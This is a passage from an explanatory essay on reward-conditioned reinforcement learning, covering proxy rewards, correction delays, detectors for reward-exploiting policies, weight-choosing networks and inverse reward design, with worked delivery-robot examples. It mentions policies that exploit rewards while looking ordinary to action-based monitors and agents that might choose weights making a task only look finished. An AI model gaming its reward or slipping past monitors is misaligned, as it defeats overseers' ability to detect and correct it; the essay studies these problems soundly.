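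The first theorem holds for any proxy that increases with the mentioned attributes, whatever their weights. Changing the balance between revenue and engagement changes their final levels, but diversity and well-being still fall to their minimum. Similarly, in RCRL, changing ψ among the same components doesn't protect an omitted one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that repeated correction can help. In their interactive version, the person checks the current state at regular intervals and gives the robot a new proxy, which may include different attributes. In the recommendation example, a person might check when revenue and engagement had each reached 6. Diversity and well-being would have fallen to 3.7 each, and the total would be 19.5, slightly past its peak. A new proxy for diversity and well-being would raise them again. By alternating between the two pairs, the person could keep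 the total near 20 even though no single proxy includes all four attributes.

This requires much more than a way to adjust λ. The person has to be able to see every attribute that matters, including those missing from the current proxy, and to include the neglected ones in the next proxy. The person also has to check often enough, and the robot has to be able to undo what it has done. A reward-conditioned agent could switch between proxies quickly if its reward family had components for all four attributes, but it couldn't switch at all if the family only rescaled a nominal reward that includes two of them.

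The model's assumptions are also more pessimistic than the conditions of many real tasks. Its robot optimizes without end, whereas the delivery robot has only three routes and can do limited damage on each. Improving a feature that the reward includes may also improve an omitted one instead of competing with it. The Tartu cars had no reward for courtesy to pedestrians, yet they let a moving pedestrian go first in 85 per cent of the crosswalk scenarios, perhaps because avoiding collisions often requires it.

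### Harm before the correction

Suppose the laboratory doesn't exist, the right weight is 1.5, and the robot will follow it perfectly. Until someone enters that weight, the robot still loses 3.5 on each delivery, or 140 a day at 40 deliveries a day. RCRL doesn't reduce this loss, because the agent follows its current setting.

What RCRL can save is the time needed for retraining. If people take D days to find the right setting, retraining would take another R days, and the robot would keep working throughout, then changing the input avoids

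R / (D + R)

of the total loss. With five days of retraining, the saving is 83 per cent if people find the right setting in one day, 33 per cent if they take ten days, and 8 per cent if they take sixty. A changeable setting is therefore most valuable for errors that people notice quickly, such as a robot that visibly shakes.

Automatic monitoring might shorten D, but early results were mixed. Pan and colleagues tested whether three simple detectors could identify the harmful policies among 74 from the traffic and pandemic tasks. The detectors measured how much each policy's choice of actions differed from that of a separate trusted policy, whose performance was acceptable but not outstanding. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random harmful policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

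Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five types of error. The detector that did best on the pandemic task scored 88.1 per cent there, but only 57.1 per cent on the traffic reward with the wrong scope. An operator who doesn't yet know what is wrong with the reward can't tell which detector to trust. The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the researchers left out policies they found hard to classify.

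Comparing actions may be the wrong approach for some tasks. *Correlated Proxies* found that in the glucose task, a policy could exploit its reward while choosing actions much like an ordinary policy's. The two policies differed more clearly in how often they reached particular states. Small differences in each dose can add up to a very different course of treatment.

Some mistakes do severe harm the first time they happen, as when the robot drives into lava, a crash kills someone, or a patient gets a severe overdose of insulin. Any correction made after someone notices the damage is then too late, including a new reward setting, however quickly the agent responds to it.

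Phase transitions make it harder to judge this risk in advance. A car controlled by a small network may merge smoothly in tests, but a larger network trained on the same reward may make it stop on the ramp. Pan and colleagues found little warning before such changes, so an operator who replaces the network should repeat the safety tests even if the reward and its settings stay the same.

An operator can limit the loss by supervising the first deliveries closely. Twenty supervised Fast runs would lose 70 in total and give people plenty of chances to complain about the disturbance. But a short trial will probably miss rare accidents. If a route causes serious damage once in 200 runs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the first 20 runs cause none.

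## Choosing a reward setting when the right one is uncertain

A reward-conditioned agent acts on whatever setting it receives, so it needs a good one. RCRL leaves the choice to the user, and Nauman and colleagues contrast it with methods that infer the current task from the agent's experience. A person can choose the setting, a program can estimate it from people's judgements, or a second network can learn to pick it. Each of these has its own objective, which can also be wrong.

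### Settings chosen by an operator

The people who tuned AMOR's dancing robot could see it shake and knew which weight to raise. *PCHC* (2026) gives the user of a humanoid robot similar control, through weights that add up to 1, but doesn't let the user change the essential task rewards. An operator can also consider things the robot doesn't measure, such as complaints.

But an operator's interests may differ from those of the people affected. A manager whose bonus depends on how many parcels are delivered has little reason to raise the delivery robot's λ, because the disturbance affects other people.

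An operator can also misjudge what a setting does. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested one driving policy under three hand-written profiles, in traffic that followed a simple rule-based model. The aggressive profile had the most collisions, but the cautious one had slightly more than the normal one. The paper attributes this to hesitation, which can cause dangerous encounters in dense traffic. An operator who chose "cautious" for safety would have got more collisions and fewer completed trips than with "normal". It is safer to run the agent at several settings and choose from the results.

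### Settings inferred from comparisons and corrections

A program can ask people which of two routes they prefer instead of asking them for a number. Someone who prefers Slow to Fast must have a λ above 0.8, provided they care only about progress and disturbance. The answer doesn't show whether their λ is 0.9 or 1.5, but the robot doesn't need to know that to choose between these two routes. A correction gives similar information. A supervisor who sends the robot round the back has made the same comparison, unless they did it for a temporary reason such as a spill in the corridor.

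People also make mistakes. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and each answer matches the true value 80 per cent of the time. Three answers in favour of Slow then raise the probability of 1.5 to 98 per cent. This assumes the mistakes are independent, which they may not be if all three people work in the same quiet office. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies more generally when noisy comparisons can identify a reward with several objectives, and how many comparisons that takes.

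Comparisons can also reveal a missing reward component. Suppose people prefer Detour to Slow, although Slow makes more progress with less disturbance. No positive λ fits that preference, so either people made a mistake or they care about something the reward omits, such as vibration. A program that reports the best-fitting λ should also report how well it fits, because the value alone would not show this problem.

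*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses comparisons to learn the reward components themselves. For a given set of weights, each comparison records which of two runs is better, or that neither clearly is. The method fits a reward model with one output per objective and trains a policy that takes the weights as an input. This would help if nobody could write a formula for disturbance, but someone would still have to choose λ afterwards.

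### A second network that adjusts the weights

A network can adjust a robot's reward weights several times a second, which is too fast for an operator. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 to carry two loose, stacked boxes on a flat board with no rim. If the robot moves too briskly, the boxes slide off. If it moves too carefully, it has trouble crossing rough ground.

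Their system, PAMORT, has two parts, a walking policy and a weight adjuster. The policy takes two weights as inputs, one for movement and one for the payload. The weights add up to 1, and during training the simulator draws them uniformly for each episode. The researchers then freeze the policy and train the adjuster, a second network, to choose new weights every 0.08 seconds. The adjuster has no direct information about the boxes and relies on the robot's sensors for its own joints and body.

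In one crossing of a steep slope, the payload weight was about 0.95 while the robot stood still and between 0.5 and 0.7 as it set off on flat ground. It rose to about 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down.

On the physical robot, PAMORT completed 68 of 80 trials, and a policy with fixed reward weights completed 54. If the trials are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 30 percentage points. The advantage was much smaller in simulation, where the success rates for the two-box stack were 68.7 and 65.0 per cent. PAMORT's walking policy also trained on twice as many simulated robots at once, so the adjuster may not explain all of the advantage.

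A better test compares the adjuster with fixed settings of the same walking policy. When Namura and colleagues picked the best fixed setting for each terrain and payload in hindsight, the success rate was 73.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent for the adjuster. Choosing in hindsight favours settings that were lucky in those trials, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, the adjuster's main benefit appears to be avoiding a search for a good setting beforehand.

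The adjuster learns from a reward with fixed weights, so someone still has to choose the weights for that reward. It covers speed, turning, and the alignment and sideways acceleration of the boxes, and an episode ends if a box falls. It leaves out the walking policy's penalties for high joint torque, energy use and pushing joints past their limits. Those penalties belong to the movement group, so they count for less when the adjuster raises the payload weight, and the adjuster's own reward doesn't fall if the strain on the joints increases as a result. The walking policy trained with the penalties, which limits the risk but doesn't remove it.

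The fixed reward also sets how much speed to give up for a steadier load. Someone who carries glassware one day and bricks the next would want different trade-offs, but PAMORT's adjuster has no input for that preference. They would have to retrain the adjuster or set the weights by hand.

### Retrying failures under other settings

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, use different settings during training to improve a policy at one chosen setting. They started with a reward-conditioned driving policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play. Most of its remaining failures were timeouts, in which the car kept giving way until it ran out of time. CounterPlay deals with each failure in four steps:

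1. It returns to an earlier moment, chosen by the critic's value estimates. This is the latest stored moment at which the estimate was still at least halfway between its recent peak and its value at the failure.
2. It replays the scene from there under five settings: cautious, normal, aggressive and the two midpoints between them. The other cars keep their own settings and react to what happens. It also replays the original setting for comparison.
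3. It ranks the retries, first by whether the car reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road, then by how few other vehicles crashed or left the road, and then by arrival time. It rejects a retry if any other vehicle has a new or earlier accident than in the replay of the original.
4. It runs the best retry again with fresh random choices. If the retry succeeds again, CounterPlay trains the policy to drive that way at the normal setting.

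The tests used 1,000 difficult traffic scenes with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. The score is out of 100, and a trip scores zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision.

| Training after the first 100 billion steps | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| 1 billion more steps of self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| Imitating the aggressive setting everywhere | 65.4 | 4.46% |
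| CounterPlay, aggressive retries only | 65.8 | 3.06% |
| CounterPlay, all five settings | 66.6 | 2.57% |

CounterPlay fixed 45.9 per cent of the original policy's timeouts, while ordinary self-play fixed 4.9 per cent. Imitating the aggressive setting alone achieved most of the gain in score, so much of that gain came from driving more assertively. The search and its checks mainly made the assertive driving safer, although ordinary self-play still had the fewest at-fault collisions.

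Wei and colleagues also tried ranking each retry by its return under the setting that produced it, and the score fell to 63.4. In the delivery robot example, such a ranking would always favour Fast, which earns 7 at λ = 0.5, over Slow, which earns 4.5 at λ = 1.5, because the lower λ penalizes disturbance less. Comparing settings therefore requires a standard that stays the same for all of them.

CounterPlay's simple standard can also be wrong, because it counts accidents to other vehicles but not hard braking, near misses or delays. A retry that forces another driver to brake sharply can pass every check and become an example for the policy to copy. Wei and colleagues propose measuring what happens to the vehicles around the trained policy. They also note that the search can find only styles already among the five hand-chosen settings.

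In *SUN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Kuafu, a system they built for robot arms. It separates the two jobs more strictly. An AI agent tunes the relative reward weights during training but can't change the definition of the task, and a separate rule, fixed beforehand, determines whether the robot has succeeded. For opening a drawer, the rule is based on how far the drawer has moved. This separation keeps the agent from choosing weights that merely make the task look finished. But a robot that yanks the drawer open and spills its contents would pass, so people have to check the rule as carefully as they would check a reward.

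### Choosing which settings to train on

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* objected that GigaFlow moves the design work from the reward to the distribution of its coefficients. The same objection could be made against training under many settings in general. That paper's own conditioned policy has ten coefficients, which leaves a lot to tune.

Results from language models support the objection. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained models to follow weights on pairs of qualities. Training on mostly balanced weights produced a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the range collapsed for humour and helpfulness. Training on more extreme weights restored it. A designer would have had trouble predicting this before training.

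Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution automatically, using a second algorithm that keeps shifting training towards the weights at which the current model scores worst. MAESTRO achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of the tests, which had up to three objectives. It took 8.95 hours of graphics-processor time, less than half as much as any alternative.

A low return doesn't always mean that a model needs more practice. The best possible return for the delivery robot is 7 at λ = 0.5 and 4.5 at λ = 1.5. An algorithm that always trains on the setting with the lowest return would keep choosing λ = 1.5, even after the robot had mastered both settings. The shortfall from the best achievable return would be a better guide, but it is much harder to measure.

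The objection is also less serious because a rough guess may be enough when a designer trains on a range of rewards. The range only has to include the right value and give the agent enough practice with it, whereas training on one reward requires putting λ on the correct side of 0.8. RCRL worked well on the nominal task with several distributions of alternative rewards, though Nauman and colleagues regard the choice of informative and compatible rewards as an open problem. Someone also still has to choose the setting after training.

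### The stated reward as evidence

A robot could also treat the reward it receives as a clue to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design. They assume that a designer tests a reward in some training environment and tends to choose one that produces good behaviour there:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × J)

Here J is the return of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, measured under the intended reward, and β describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

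Suppose the delivery robot's designer could have written only λ = 0.5 or λ = 1.5, each is equally likely to be the intended value, and β = 1. In the busy building, the robot takes Fast with λ = 0.5 and Slow with λ = 1.5. A designer who intends 0.5 values Fast at 7 and Slow at 5.5, so the formula gives an 82 per cent chance that they write 0.5. A designer who intends 1.5 values Fast at 1 and Slow at 4.5, so the chance that they write 0.5 is only 3 per cent. If the designer wrote 0.5, the probability that they intended 1.5 is therefore about 3.5 per cent.

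If the designer tested the robot at night in an empty building, neither route disturbed anyone, so both settings produced Fast. The stated value of 0.5 is then no evidence about λ, and the intended value is still as likely to be 1.5 as 0.5. The same stated reward can therefore be trustworthy in one environment and not in another, depending on where the designer tested it.

In the lava example, the engineer tested her robot on maps with only dirt, grass and a target. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the stated reward is evidence about grass but not about lava. Suppose the direct route across lava scores 8 before any reward or penalty for the lava, and the route around it scores 6. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the direct route averages 8, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives across. A robot that plans for the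 worst case goes around, because the direct route could score −2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of planning on simulated maps that were 5 per cent lava, although the training map had none. A robot that planned this way entered lava less often than one that took its reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each patch of ground. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

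A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also assumes that designers know what they want and make mistakes only when turning it into a reward. If the delivery robot's designer sincerely but wrongly believed that people would accept λ = 0.5, testing in the busy building would lead the robot to assign a probability of 96.5 per cent to the wrong value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and doesn't cover systematic biases.

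A reward-conditioned agent could reduce the computation needed for the inference. The original method has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward to predict the resulting behaviour, which becomes a bottleneck in complex environments. A conditioned agent has already learned a behaviour for each setting, so a designer could run it at many settings in the training environment and record the components. The accuracy of the inference would then be limited by how well the agent's behaviour matches each setting.

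### Average, worst case and regret

When a range of rewards is plausible, the robot can choose the route with the highest expected return. If the reward is linear, a route's expected return is the sum of its component totals, each multiplied by its average weight, so the robot only needs to find the best route for the average weights. For example, if λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the user can enter 1, and a well-trained agent will take Slow. This works only if the robot won't learn more about λ along the way.

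Averaging also requires the candidate rewards to be in comparable units. Multiplying every weight in a reward by the same positive number changes the average but not the best route under that reward. With progress weighted at 1 in both candidates, the average λ is 1. If the second candidate is instead written as 0.1 for progress and 0.15 for disturbance, the average weights become 0.55 and 0.325. This is equivalent to a λ of about 0.59, and the robot takes the Fast route.

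When the reward is a product, averaging its specification doesn't give the average reward. For example, if a speed score of 0.4 is raised to an exponent that is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average reward is 0.58, but the average exponent, 1, gives a reward of 0.4. A designer could instead calculate the average reward for each stored step and train on it as an additional alternative reward.

A user who cares about the worst case, or about how much better another choice would have been, may not want the average. Regret is the robot's shortfall from the best return available under the true λ. For λ between 0.5 and 1.5, the choices compare as follows:

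| Choice | Return at λ = 0.5 | Return at λ = 1.5 | Average | Worst case | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Fast | 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Always Slow | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Fast in 30% of episodes | 5.95 | 3.45 | 4.7 | 3.45 | 1.05 |

Slow has the best average and the best worst case. To reduce the largest expected regret, however, the robot should sometimes take Fast. If it does so with probability p, its expected regret is 1.5(1 − p) at λ = 0.5 and 3.5p at λ = 1.5. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.3, where both are 1.05. A user could get this mixture from a conditioned agent by entering 0.5 in a random 30 per cent of episodes and 1.5 in the rest. But 1.05 is an average. Any one Fast delivery still has a regret of 3.5 if the right λ is 1.5, and a low average may not matter to the people who have to get out of the robot's way.

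The worst case also depends on what counts as zero. In the table, a parked robot scores zero, which makes Slow the safer choice. If Fast counts as zero instead, Slow scores 5λ − 4, which could be as low as −1.5, so the same rule selects Fast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of reference point made a substantial difference. Using the typical behaviour from the training environment as zero worked best in their tests, though they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

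### Why averaging the critic's values can mislead

Choosing the action with the highest average Q(s, a, ψ) over the plausible settings assumes that the agent will find out the right setting immediately after its first action. An RCRL agent's critic already estimates these Q values, but each one assumes that the agent will act under the corresponding ψ from the next step on.

Suppose the delivery robot can start on the back route straight away, or first go to a lobby from which it can take either route. The lobby adds a cost of 0.5. If λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the back route averages 5. For the lobby, the critic assumes Fast at 0.5 and Slow at 1.5, which gives

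(7 + 4.5)/2 − 0.5 = 5.25

So the robot goes to the lobby. When it arrives, λ is still unknown, and its best option is Slow, with an average of 4.5. The robot gave up reward to be able to choose later, but gained no information to guide that choice.

If somebody in the lobby can tell the robot the right λ, 5.25 is correct and the trip is worthwhile. If the robot could learn λ without going to the lobby, knowing it would be worth 0.75 per delivery, or 30 a day at 40 deliveries, and the robot could use one answer for many days. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to dealing with misspecified rewards.

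RCRL does none of this by itself. It draws many values of ψ during training, but how often it draws each one is chosen for training and doesn't represent how likely that value is to be the intended reward. To make an RCRL agent cautious, a designer would have to add an estimate of those probabilities, a rule for acting on them, and a way for the robot to ask for clarification.
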